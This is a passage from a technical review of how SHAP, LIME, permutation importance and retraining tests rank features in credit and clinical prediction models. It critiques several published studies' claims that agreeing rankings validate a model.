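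### More confidence without better decisions

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice among eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in absent features, affects the decisions of people who use the explanations. Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five data sets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. The predictions came from LightGBM ensembles and logistic regressions. In each review, the person saw the model's score, usually with a chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values, and decided whether the case was a risk. For comparison, some reviews showed the score without an explanation.

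The table gives results for six of the eight versions. Accuracy and confidence are odds ratios relative to no explanation, so a value above 1 means more correct decisions or more confidence. Clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| Values used for absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Correct top feature shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background rows (interventional SHAP) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
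| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
| Similar cases (conditional SHAP) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
| Cases with the opposite prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but three raised confidence substantially. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations may lead people to trust a model too much. The accuracy estimates are imprecise, though. Even the highest has a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.7, so either a moderate benefit or a small harm is possible.

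To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to approximate each version's SHAP values. The last column shows how often, on average, the approximation had the same top feature as a much more thorough calculation. The two versions that raised reviewers' confidence most were also the least accurately approximated. The charts for these versions often showed the wrong top feature by the method's own definition, so the reviewers' confidence was no evidence that the explanations were faithful.

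The usual quality scores did not predict which explanations reviewers found clear or convincing. Reviewers were less confident when explanations concentrated importance on fewer features, though many researchers assume such explanations are easier to use. A hospital or bank therefore can't choose a method for its staff from faithfulness scores alone, or judge faithfulness by asking staff which explanation they prefer.

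### Choosing the reasons for a credit refusal

The choice of method can also change the principal reasons that a US lender must give when it refuses credit. The official commentary on the rule, Regulation B, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually scored, but it doesn't prescribe a method for selecting them. Shanklin and colleagues analysed a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed and for which the bank later filed a patent application. It has four steps:

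1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose the profile of an approved applicant as a reference.
3. Use the Shapley formula to divide the difference in log-odds of default between the applicant and the reference among the factors.
4. Report the factors with the largest shares.

Interventional SHAP can explain a refusal by comparing the applicant with a single reference profile, used as the only background row. Suppose each percentage point of a card limit in use adds 0.04 to the log-odds, and each recent credit inquiry adds 0.3. The refused applicant uses 60% of the limit and has four inquiries. Compared with someone who barely passed, with 55% and one inquiry, card use contributes 0.2 and inquiries contribute 0.9, so inquiries are the main reason for the refusal. Compared with a very strong applicant, with 10% and no inquiries,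 card use contributes 2.0 and inquiries contribute 1.2, so card use becomes the main reason.

The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a strong reference profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature, but the procedure also allows other profiles. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the pass mark, because the notice has to explain why the applicant was refused rather than approved. The commentary supports this choice with an example in which the lender compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

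Interactions are harder to resolve. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high card use add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
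| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. If the applicant were 3.5 above the cut-off, correcting card use alone would get the loan approved, but correcting either of the two named reasons alone would not. If the card-use figure in the applicant's file were wrong, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

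Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. If the model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and the applicant has both, correcting one doesn't remove the penalty, so neither factor would get any credit for it. The Shapley formula would give each factor half.

The commentary doesn't settle which ranking to use. It forbids leaving out a principal reason, but it doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using Shapley shares has to justify them by the purpose of the notice, which includes helping applicants find errors and improve their applications. A lender could calculate both rankings for every refusal and review the cases where the reasons differ.

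## Published clinical models: conflicting rankings and conflicting reasons for one patient

Researchers who publish clinical models sometimes rank a model's features with two or three methods. Some explain why the rankings conflict, and others present matching rankings as validation. Readers can check both claims against what each method computes and which model it describes.

### A diabetes model with three rankings

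Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, merged two data sets that have only age and body mass index (BMI) in common. One holds the clinical records of 100,000 patients, including blood glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over two to three months. Doctors use both to diagnose diabetes. The other holds 253,680 people's answers to a US telephone survey about health and habits. Where a row had no value for a column, the researchers filled in the column's median from the training data. HbA1c therefore has the same value in about 72% of rows, and survey columns such as high cholesterol each have a single value in the other 28%.

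The model is a stack. A random forest, an XGBoost model and a LightGBM model each predict a probability, and a logistic regression combines the three. On held-out data, the stack gives a random person with diabetes a higher score than a random person without it 84.8% of the time (an AUC of 0.848). These are the published ranks:

| Feature | Measured in | SHAP | LIME | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
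| High blood pressure (self-reported) | Survey | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| BMI | Both | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| High cholesterol | Survey | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Age | Both | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| HbA1c | Clinical records | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Blood glucose | Clinical records | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| Physical activity | Survey | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| Smoking | Survey | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fruit | Survey | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Vegetables | Survey | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Hypertension (recorded diagnosis) | Clinical records | 11 | 5 | 7 |
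| Heart disease | Clinical records | 12 | 4 | 3 |

High blood pressure ranks first by SHAP, eighth by LIME and last by permutation importance. Only smoking has nearly the same rank by all three methods.

### Correlations that don't fit their p-values

Kishore and Navaneethan summarise the conflict with three Spearman correlations, none of them statistically significant. Two of the three are probably wrong, because they fit neither their own p-values nor the published ranks:

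| Pair | Published correlation | Published p-value | p-value that fits the published correlation | Correlation recomputed from the ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and permutation | −0.456 | 0.141 | 0.14 | −0.451 |
| SHAP and LIME | 0.242 | 0.737 | 0.45 | 0.109 |
| Permutation and LIME | 0.149 | 0.350 | 0.64 | −0.296 |

The recomputed correlations fit all three published p-values. The article's introduction also gives the largest correlation as 0.1086, which matches the recomputed figure for SHAP and LIME. The error matters most for the correlation between permutation importance and LIME, which changes from weakly positive to negative.

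With 12 features, a correlation of −0.45 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.8 to 0.2. The interval includes zero, so the correlation isn't statistically significant, but it excludes close agreement between SHAP and permutation importance.

Some of the permutation importance ranks may be noise. Kishore and Navaneethan give a score for every feature under SHAP and LIME, but for permutation importance they mostly give only ranks. They report that shuffling BMI lowers the AUC by 0.067 and that HbA1c and glucose score close to zero. If most other features also score close to zero, the difference between second place and last could be due to the random shuffles.

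### Which model each method described

To explain the stack's predictions, Kishore and Navaneethan propose a procedure that runs TreeSHAP only on the random forest. They don't say which model produced the LIME and permutation rankings.

The forest is the least influential part of the stack. Its coefficient in the combining regression is −1.05, compared with 3.46 for LightGBM and 3.70 for XGBoost. Because the forest's coefficient is negative, the stack's predicted risk falls when the forest's rises and the other two models' predictions stay the same. The article's discussion gives different coefficients, all positive, but the forest's is again the smallest. If SHAP was applied to the forest and permutation importance to the stack, the rankings could conflict even if the two methods would agree on the same model.

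### Testing the explanations

Kishore and Navaneethan attribute high blood pressure's first place under SHAP to interactions with high cholesterol and hypertension. But no one in the merged data has measured values for both high blood pressure and hypertension, so any interaction between these two columns involves a filled-in constant. An interaction with high cholesterol is possible, because the survey asked about both. It still wouldn't explain the last place under permutation importance, which gives a feature more credit for its interactions than SHAP does. (That holds for squared error and independent inputs, and this study measured AUC.)

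They attribute high blood pressure's last place in permutation importance to substitution, in which correlated features supposedly make up for the information lost in the shuffle. The hypertension column can't do this for survey respondents, because it has the same value for all of them. High cholesterol may carry some of the same information, but if the two columns had shared an effect during training, high blood pressure's SHAP values would also have shrunk, and they are the largest. AUC depends only on how the model ranks people, so substitution might explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain a fall from first to last.

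In the third explanation, Kishore and Navaneethan argue that shuffling HbA1c mostly replaces the constant with itself and so barely affects accuracy. That happens in only 0.717², or 51%, of rows. The constant replaces a real measurement in another 20%, a real measurement replaces the constant in a further 20%, and one patient's measurement replaces another's in the remaining 8%. Nearly every patient with a real HbA1c value therefore loses it.

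Filling a column with a constant does lower its permutation importance, but it lowers SHAP by the same proportion. Suppose a blood test is positive for 10% of patients and a positive result adds 0.85 to the predicted risk, in an additive model that makes no errors. The table compares a column that records the test for everyone with one that records it for 28.3% of patients and is filled in as "negative" for the rest:

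| Score | Recorded for everyone | Recorded for 28.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.153 | 0.047 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 0.130 | 0.040 |
| Mean absolute LIME coefficient | 0.85 | 0.85 |

SHAP and permutation importance both fall by 69%. The lower scores are correct as averages over all patients, since the model can use the test for fewer of them. LIME's score stays the same, because in an additive model its coefficient doesn't depend on how rare positive tests are. To measure how much the model relies on the test in patients whose doctors measured it, an analyst can shuffle the column among only those patients, which gives 0.130 again.

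The constants therefore probably explain much of the conflict between SHAP and LIME, but not the conflict between SHAP and permutation importance. The average published ranks fit this account:

| Features | SHAP | LIME | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four measured only in the clinical records | 8.5 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Six measured only in the survey | 6.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 |

All four clinical features rank higher by LIME than by SHAP, while permutation importance treats the two groups about equally.

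In one passage, Kishore and Navaneethan also attribute high blood pressure's last place to constants, saying that the column is constant for 71.7% of the test set. This is backwards, because the 71.7% are the survey respondents, who answered the question. The vegetable column comes from the same survey and has the same share of constants, yet it ranks second.

They argue that shuffling the vegetable column disrupts a whole cluster of healthy habits, but the procedure leaves the answers about fruit, exercise and smoking in place. They also use correlation to explain opposite results, a low rank for high blood pressure and a high one for vegetables. Shuffling the correlated columns together would test both explanations.

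Heart disease ranks last by SHAP and third by permutation importance. Kishore and Navaneethan suggest that the constants in the lifestyle columns prevent SHAP from capturing its interactions. A simpler possibility is that few people have heart disease on record, but it sharply raises their predicted risk. Mean absolute SHAP ranks such features low. Averaging the squared SHAP values would test this explanation.

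### Studies that report agreement

Five other studies report that explanations agree, but they compare different things. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* (Li, 2026) and *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models* (Ay Gul, 2026) compare SHAP with LIME. The second of these studies classifiers that infer where a person is looking from electrical signals around the eyes. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026) and *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy* (Fernández Alba, Carral San Laureano and colleagues, 2026) mainly compare models with one another. *Predicting Hungry Bone Syndrome with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Baloi, Sandesc and colleagues, 2026) is about a severe fall in blood calcium after parathyroid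 surgery.

| Study | Comparison | Models explained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | SHAP with LIME | One logistic regression | Same top three of 15 features |
| Ay Gul | SHAP over many samples with LIME on selected, correctly classified samples | Four tree models, each compared with itself | Spearman 0.83 (forest), 0.81 (CatBoost), 0.72 (XGBoost), 0.24 (single tree) |
| Alalawi | SHAP with SHAP | Forest, XGBoost and LightGBM, compared with one another | Spearman 0.92 to 0.96 |
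| Alalawi | SHAP over 50 patients with LIME for one patient per disease stage | The same three, each compared with itself | Three or four of the top five features shared |
| Fernández Alba and colleagues | SHAP with SHAP | Forest and XGBoost, each compared with a logistic regression | Spearman 0.69 and 0.88 |
| Baloi and colleagues | SHAP with permutation importance | XGBoost for SHAP, random forest for permutation importance | Same dominant feature |

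Li tested ten algorithms, including five ensembles, but explained only the most accurate, a logistic regression, so the result isn't about a tree ensemble. Logistic regression adds up the features' effects in log-odds, which leaves SHAP and LIME little room to differ. The top feature in both rankings is ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. But the data come from a public repository that doesn't disclose how the "high risk" labels were assigned. If they came from a rule based on ejection fraction, both methods would be correct that the model relies on it, but we would learn nothing about heart failure from their agreement.

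Ay Gul's comparison is more relevant because both methods explained the same forest. With 31 features, a correlation of 0.83 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Restricting LIME to correctly classified samples hardly matters here, since the forest classified almost all samples correctly. The choice of samples could matter more, because the SHAP ranking covers many samples and LIME covers only the selected ones.

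Permutation importance gives very different results for the same forest. Shuffling the top SHAP feature, the upper quartile of the horizontal signal, did not lower the classification score. Many of the 31 features are summaries of the same two signals, and a simple classifier using only the two signals' means made no errors. The forest can therefore still choose the right class when any one summary is shuffled, although its predicted probabilities may change.

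SHAP and LIME agreed least on the single tree, which depended heavily on a few features, and most on the model that could do without any single feature Ay Gul tested. Shuffling one feature cut the tree's score from 1.00 to 0.51, yet the correlation between SHAP and LIME was only 0.24. Features that the tree never uses may explain part of the low correlation. If a tree used six of the 31 features, and both methods ranked those six identically but ranked the other 25 in random order, the correlation would average only 0.48.

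Alalawi's correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 are between SHAP rankings from three tree ensembles trained on the same patients. They are good evidence that the models learned similar rankings, but they can't be used to detect a bias in SHAP, because the same bias would affect all three rankings. Alalawi also highlights cholinesterase, an enzyme made in the liver, as the leading marker of cirrhosis in the two boosted models. The SHAP scores come from 50 test patients, and only about 5% of the test set had cirrhosis, so a representative sample would include two or three patients with the disease. The ranking therefore mostly reflects why the models gave the other patients a low probability of cirrhosis.

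Fernández Alba and colleagues make a similar comparison and interpret it more cautiously. Microcalcifications, hypoechogenicity (a dark appearance on ultrasound) and age were the top three features in all their rankings, and the next three were the same except for one change of order. They call this agreement descriptive and note that it doesn't rule out nonlinear effects. Neither ensemble predicted cancer significantly better than the logistic regression (AUCs of 0.843 and 0.844, against 0.838).

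Baloi and colleagues computed SHAP values for an XGBoost model and permutation importance for a random forest, so any difference between the rankings could have come from either the method or the model. The XGBoost model was fitted to all 90 patients and had different settings from the one whose accuracy they tested. Both rankings put alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that reflects bone turnover, first. Its mean absolute SHAP value was 3.37, against 0.52 for the next feature, creatinine. Its permutation importance was 0.205, against 0.013. Gaps this large leave little doubt that both models rely mainly on this enzyme. Both methods may understate that reliance, because two other columns are products of the enzyme level and another variable, and shuffling the enzyme column leaves them unchanged.

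Their agreement that creatinine comes second is much weaker evidence. If the score was the share of patients classified correctly, a loss of 0.013 is about one patient in 90.

### What agreement can validate

Baloi and colleagues describe permutation importance as a "model-agnostic validation of feature rankings", and Li calls the combination of SHAP and LIME a validated framework. In medicine, validating a predictor usually means checking that it predicts the outcome in new patients. Agreement between SHAP and LIME can't show this, because neither method uses the true outcomes. Permutation importance does use them, but any fault in how the researchers defined or recorded them also affects its results.

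The parathyroid study may have a fault of this kind. Its definition of the syndrome included raised alkaline phosphatase after surgery as a supporting sign, so the definition itself could have created part of the link between the syndrome and the enzyme's level before surgery. Comparing SHAP with permutation importance would not have revealed this. Baloi and colleagues checked for it by redefining the outcome using calcium alone and repeating the analysis. A model with alkaline phosphatase as its only input still had an AUC of 0.929, compared with 0.958 under the original definition.

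The AUC of 0.958 is also better evidence for the predictor than the matching rankings are. The best of the eight models that used all 24 features reached 0.941. All 26 patients with a level above 300 units per litre developed the syndrome, and none of the 11 with a level below 150 did. These results come from one hospital, so they still need checking elsewhere.

Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a guide for clinical researchers. In their heart-disease example, a random forest and a logistic regression both gave high importance to chest pain and an electrocardiogram reading. Padmanabhan and colleagues take this agreement as a sign of internal consistency, but warn that matching rankings don't indicate how well a model predicts.

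Agreement can support the narrower claim that a particular model relies on a feature, but only if both methods explain that model and could realistically have disagreed. Of these comparisons, Ay Gul's comes closest to meeting those conditions for a tree ensemble. Even there, agreement is evidence that the forest's output depends on a feature, but not that its accuracy does.

### From a global ranking to one patient's reasons

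Kishore and Navaneethan propose turning their conflicting rankings into messages for clinicians. Their system flags a feature if its SHAP and permutation ranks differ by more than three places. Their example message begins "High blood pressure is unusually important for this patient". But they report that ten of the 12 features are flagged for every patient without blood results (the published ranks give eight), so these flags can't show what is unusual about any one of those patients. They also suggest in the message that high blood pressure matters because it occurs together with high cholesterol and hypertension, but for survey respondents the hypertension value is a filled-in constant.

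Alalawi applied LIME to the cirrhosis patient in the test set who was closest to the average for that stage. The SHAP rankings available for comparison average over 50 patients and ignore signs, so they don't explain this patient's prediction. In the table, a plus means that, according to LIME, the patient's value moves the prediction towards cirrhosis, and a minus means that it moves the prediction away. GGT is another liver enzyme, and bilirubin is a waste product that the liver normally removes.

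| Measurement | LIME, forest | LIME, XGBoost | LIME, LightGBM | SHAP rank over many patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin | − | − | − | Top three for cirrhosis in all three models |
| Cholinesterase | − | − | − | Second for cirrhosis in the forest, first in the others |
| GGT | + | − | + | Second over all stages in the forest, fourth in the others |
| Bilirubin | + | + | + | Fourth over all stages in the forest, fifth in the others |

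The signs for albumin and cholinesterase are surprising because the liver makes both and their levels fall in cirrhosis, so a typical cirrhosis patient's low values should count towards the diagnosis. Alalawi presents cholinesterase as the clearest point of agreement between SHAP and LIME, but that comparison is based only on whether a feature is in the top five, not on its sign.

There are at least two possible reasons for the minus signs. The first is that LIME compares the patient's bin with the other bins, including the lowest, where cirrhosis is most likely. Alalawi drew the bins from training data with synthetic patients added until each of the four stages made up a quarter of the rows, so a typical cirrhosis patient could easily fall just above the lowest quarter. The second is that the models may not have predicted cirrhosis for this patient. Alalawi explained the probability of cirrhosis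 regardless of which stage the model predicted, and each ensemble missed two of the six cirrhosis patients in the test set. The patient's bins and predicted probabilities would help show which reason is right.

The order of the features differs too. For the forest, LIME's top five were albumin, cholinesterase, GGT, ALP (alkaline phosphatase) and bilirubin. SHAP's were AST (a liver enzyme), GGT, cholinesterase, bilirubin and ALP. The lists share four features, but none is in the same position in both. Two random lists of five from 12 features would overlap this much only about 5% of the time. The mismatch is partly because this SHAP list covers all disease stages. In the forest's SHAP ranking for cirrhosis alone, albumin moves into the top three.

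The sizes of the scores aren't comparable. LIME's weights are differences in probability, but for the hepatitis stage, Alalawi's SHAP values for LightGBM range from about −3 to 3. A probability can't change by 3, so these values must be on the model's raw scale. The forest's SHAP values are on the probability scale and are much smaller. Alalawi suggests that boosted ensembles often have larger SHAP values, but the difference in scale is enough to explain the gap.

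LIME gave albumin and cholinesterase the same sign in all three ensembles, but this does not show that low albumin is evidence against cirrhosis. A clinician also could not tell from these charts whether GGT raised this patient's risk, because its sign differs between models. The models may really treat GGT differently, or the difference may come from variation in LIME's weights between runs, which Alalawi did not measure.

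### Reading the sizes in a SHAP chart

A second patient shows that looking only at the largest scores can be misleading. Padmanabhan and colleagues used SHAP to explain a random forest's prediction of heart disease for Patient 22. The SHAP values are in units of probability and add up to −0.1915, which the researchers describe as a risk about 36% below average. The average prediction must therefore be about 0.527, and this patient's about 0.335.

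| Feature | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Chest pain type | −0.15 |
| ST slope (an electrocardiogram reading) | +0.14 |
| The other nine features together | about −0.18 |

The scores of the two top-ranked features nearly cancel each other out, so the other nine features account for almost all of the difference from the average. A summary that named only those two would leave out most of why the predicted risk is low.

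LIME could rank these two features in the opposite order without contradicting SHAP, as in the earlier example of the symptom and the disease. LIME's coefficients would be about −0.20 for chest pain and +0.28 for ST slope if the forest were additive, a quarter of patients had Patient 22's type of chest pain, and half had Patient 22's ST slope.

The SHAP chart shows that Patient 22's type of chest pain lowered the forest's output relative to the average patient and that the ST slope raised it. The chart doesn't establish that 0.335 is a reliable estimate of this patient's risk, because Padmanabhan and colleagues trained the forest without holding back any patients for testing. It also doesn't show that a different ST slope would lower the prediction by 0.14.

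## Checking a ranking by removing features and retraining models

Comparing explanations can't reveal a mistake that they all make. To look for one, an analyst can delete the top-ranked features, or train new models and check whether the ranking stays the same. Deleting features from a fixed model tests whether that model relies on them, while retraining without them tests whether the remaining features hold the same information.

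### Deleting the top-ranked features

A deletion test replaces the values of the top-ranked features and measures how far the fixed model's output moves. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* ran one on six models that predict whether medical supplies travel by air. Two were tree ensembles, three were neural networks and one was a logistic regression. The table gives the average change in the predicted probability, in percentage points:

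| Features replaced | Replaced by training averages | Replaced by random values |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 | 19.3 |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 | 17.9 |
| Five at random | 4.7 | 5.9 |

Both rankings clearly beat random selection, but this is a weak test. The models have 47 features, most of which hardly matter, and five features picked at random include on average only about 0.5 of the top five. A ranking could put several features in the wrong order and still pass. The result supports only the claim that SHAP and LIME both find features that matter, which is weaker than the study's conclusion that the models' different rankings reflect real differences between the models.

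Deletion also creates unrealistic rows. Of the 47 features, 38 are yes/no columns for the destination country. Replacing a value in the Nigeria column with the column's average gives about 0.13, which no shipment has. A tree that splits this column at 0.5 sends 0.13 down the "no" branch, so a shipment to Nigeria then has no destination. Random replacement values avoid fractions but can give a shipment two destinations.

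SHAP, LIME and permutation importance query the model on the same kind of rows as a deletion test does, so the test can repeat their errors. Permutation importance is itself a deletion test for one feature at a time. For Zhu and Apley's random forest, a deletion test that replaced features with random values would therefore have confirmed SHAP's wrong ranking of two correlated features.

### Retraining without a feature

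Leave-one-out importance is how much a model's error on new patients increases when the analyst retrains it without the feature.

Suppose the three-input model, risk = 0.10 + 0.24A + 0.40BC, predicts every outcome exactly. The table also has a column D, which the model ignores. D is a second record of the same measurement as A and matches it for 90% of patients. A new model trained without A can use D instead. These are the increases in squared error:

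| Test | No copy of A | D matches A for 90% | D matches A exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle A in the fixed model | 0.0288 | 0.0288 | 0.0288 |
| Retrain without A | 0.0144 | 0.0052 | 0 |
| Retrain without A and D | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |

Shuffling gives the same result in every column because this model uses only A. Retraining measures what A adds to the other features, and A adds nothing when D is an exact copy of it. Removing A and D together restores the importance score, much as shuffling correlated features together does. Even without a copy, retraining gives half the score that shuffling gives, because the retrained model uses the average effect of A while the original model receives wrong values of A after shuffling.

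Retraining can also show that a feature makes predictions worse when permutation importance does not. The earlier model had learned a spurious effect of the admission date, yet the date's permutation importance on held-out patients was zero. A model trained without the date would have a squared error 0.01 lower on those patients, so the date's leave-one-out importance is −0.01.

Dropping a column also changes how a forest trains, because it has fewer columns to choose from at each split. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) considers both dropping columns and replacing them with random substitutes. Replacement keeps the number of columns the same.

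Remove-and-retrain applies the same idea to a whole ranking by deleting the top-ranked features, training a new model and measuring the loss of accuracy. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), researchers introduced it because, without retraining, the loss reflects both the features' importance and the model's unfamiliarity with the altered inputs. The paper also reports the objection that the pattern of deletions in deletion tests can leak the outcome. For example, if an explanation ranks glucose first for ill patients and age first for healthy ones, deleting each patient's top feature lets a new model identify the ill patients by their missing glucose values.

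Testing a fixed model and retraining it can lead to different conclusions about which ranking is better. *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models* (Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues, 2024) compared path-dependent TreeSHAP with a ranking designed to pick the features whose random disturbance changes the output most. The comparison used XGBoost models of wine quality, house prices and Parkinson's symptoms. When the top features were randomized in the fixed models, the two rankings did about equally well on two data sets, and the alternative did better on house prices. When the models were retrained, SHAP did better.

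Checking local explanations by retraining takes a lot of compute because each row can have a different top three features. Gajewski and colleagues trained a model for every subset of features left after removing one, two or three. That takes 231 models for the 11 wine features and would take 17,343 for the 47 freight features.

### Shifting one feature at a time

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, used a gentler test of fixed models. Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's outputs change as expected when its inputs change, so nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. Their main score works like this:

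1. Put all features on a common scale.
2. Shift one feature of a row by a fixed amount and record the size of the change in the model's output. Repeat this for each feature.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between these changes and the absolute SHAP or LIME scores for the row.
4. Average the correlations over 50 test rows and over the models.

Of the 85 models trained on each data set, 16 for California Housing and 27 for Wine Quality had a squared error within 15% of the best. Only these were kept, and all of them were tree ensembles.

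| Measure | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank faithfulness | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Cases where shifting the top feature moved the output no more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |

Both methods found some signal, since random scores would give a rank faithfulness of about zero. But on the wine data, both scored poorly and almost the same. Similar scores don't show that their rankings matched, and even if they did, the shared ranking would be a poor guide to what a shift does. Low-ranked features weren't always irrelevant, since between 26% and 33% of the features with scores near zero still changed the prediction or the explanation by more than the study's tolerance.

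A low score doesn't always mean that the explanation is wrong. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to the risk for each standard deviation of age and 0.05 for each standard deviation of blood pressure. A patient is 0.1 standard deviations above average in age and 2 above average in blood pressure. The correct SHAP values are 0.01 and 0.10, so blood pressure ranks first. But a one-standard-deviation change in age moves the risk more than the same change in blood pressure, so age should rank first under the test. SHAP compares the patient with the average, while the test measures how sensitive the output is near the patient. For one freight shipment, this difference produced opposite signs in most of the six models. SHAP gave the quantity shipped a positive value, and LIME gave it a negative coefficient.

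Shifting a feature's value has the same weakness as deleting the feature, because changing one of 11 correlated chemical measurements can produce a combination that no real wine has. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the results depend on the size of the shift. In a tree ensemble, a small shift may not cross any cut-off, which leaves the output unchanged and produces ties.

### Equally accurate models with different rankings

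A ranking that the methods agree on may also be specific to one training run. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how this happens. When an early boosted tree splits on one feature from a correlated group, later trees fit only the remaining error, so importance can concentrate on that feature. Changing the random seed, learning rate or tree depth can swap the SHAP ranks of correlated features with almost no effect on accuracy.

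*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) measured how often pairs of features swapped order in the rankings from 50 XGBoost models trained on breast cancer data. Perimeter and area, two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98, had a flip rate of 48%, close to chance. For three other pairs with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, the rate was 28% to 42%. Each ranking may describe its own model correctly, but a finding about tumours based on only one of them is unlikely to replicate. Rankings can also be stable. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), SHAP rankings from random forests trained on elite football data had an average correlation of 0.990 across seeds.

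*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* measured how much explanations differ between models that make the same prediction. It trained XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, a random forest and a logistic regression on 24 data sets, and kept the 9,351 test rows that all five models put in the same class. Comparing every pair of models on each row gave 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of them, the two models' SHAP rankings had a Spearman correlation below 0.5.

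That figure mixes tree ensembles with a linear model. The average correlations for each kind of pair were:

| Models compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two boosted ensembles | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Random forest and a boosted ensemble | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Logistic regression and a tree ensemble | 0.40 to 0.43 |

The paper gives a rate of 55.6% for pairs that include the logistic regression, which implies roughly 22% for pairs of tree ensembles. Both rates are for explanations of single rows, which usually match less closely than global rankings such as those in the hepatitis C study. The paper also counts two models as making "the same prediction" whenever they predict the same class, so risks of 0.51 and 0.99 for one patient match even though the outputs SHAP explains are different.

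According to the paper's theorem, if the true rule contains an interaction, SHAP rankings from two tree models will agree more closely than rankings from a tree model and a linear model, no matter how large the data set is. In the proof, tree models that make the same predictions converge on the same function, so the correlation between their SHAP rankings approaches 1. A linear model can't represent the interaction, so the correlation between its ranking and a tree model's stays below 1.

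The argument depends on two meanings of "the same predictions". If it means the same class, two tree models can agree on every patient but have different outputs and SHAP values, so their correlation need not approach 1. If it means the same output for every patient, a linear model that matched a tree model would also have the same SHAP values, and the gap would disappear. The proof also assumes that SHAP values depend only on the function a model computes, which is false for path-dependent TreeSHAP.

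Two models' explanations can differ even when the true rule is additive, contrary to the theorem's further claim that the gap then disappears. Suppose risk is high at both low and high body mass index, with no interactions. Trees can learn this U shape and rank body mass index highly, while a logistic regression fits a nearly flat line and ranks it low.

The paper's control experiment is also weak. Training XGBoost with different seeds on the same rows gave a correlation of exactly 1.000, and the paper concluded that training variation explains none of the gap. But by default XGBoost uses every row and column for each tree, so changing the seed probably produced the same model again. The measured disagreement between models doesn't depend on the theorem, but the study hasn't shown that interactions cause it.

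Its most practical result is a reliability score, the average correlation between several models' SHAP rankings for one row. When the score for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. The cut-offs came from the same data, so these rates may be lower on other data.

### Explaining one combined model

An analyst with several good models can average their predictions and explain the combined model, or explain each model and average the scores. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, show that the first option is usually better for leave-one-out importance. This measure subtracts the errors of two separately trained models, so flaws in either one distort it. Averaging the scores leaves those flaws in place, while averaging the predictions removes some of them. For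 squared error, and apart from sampling noise, explaining the combined model multiplies the estimation error by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

where B is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the error falls to 55% of its previous size.

The test used data from 46,382 people in the UK Biobank to predict body mass index from the 50 blood proteins most strongly associated with it. Ten LightGBM models were trained with different settings and resampled data. The combined model explained 62% of the variation in body mass index, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models. The combined model and the averaged importance scores both identified well-known proteins such as leptin. Only the combined model also gave clear importance to two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors, which have a plausible biological link to body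 fat. The averaged scores for these two proteins had error bars that largely overlapped zero.

In simulations with forests and neural networks, the combined models predicted much better, but their permutation importance scores were barely more accurate. Permutation importance uses the same model before and after the shuffle, so much of the model's error cancels out.

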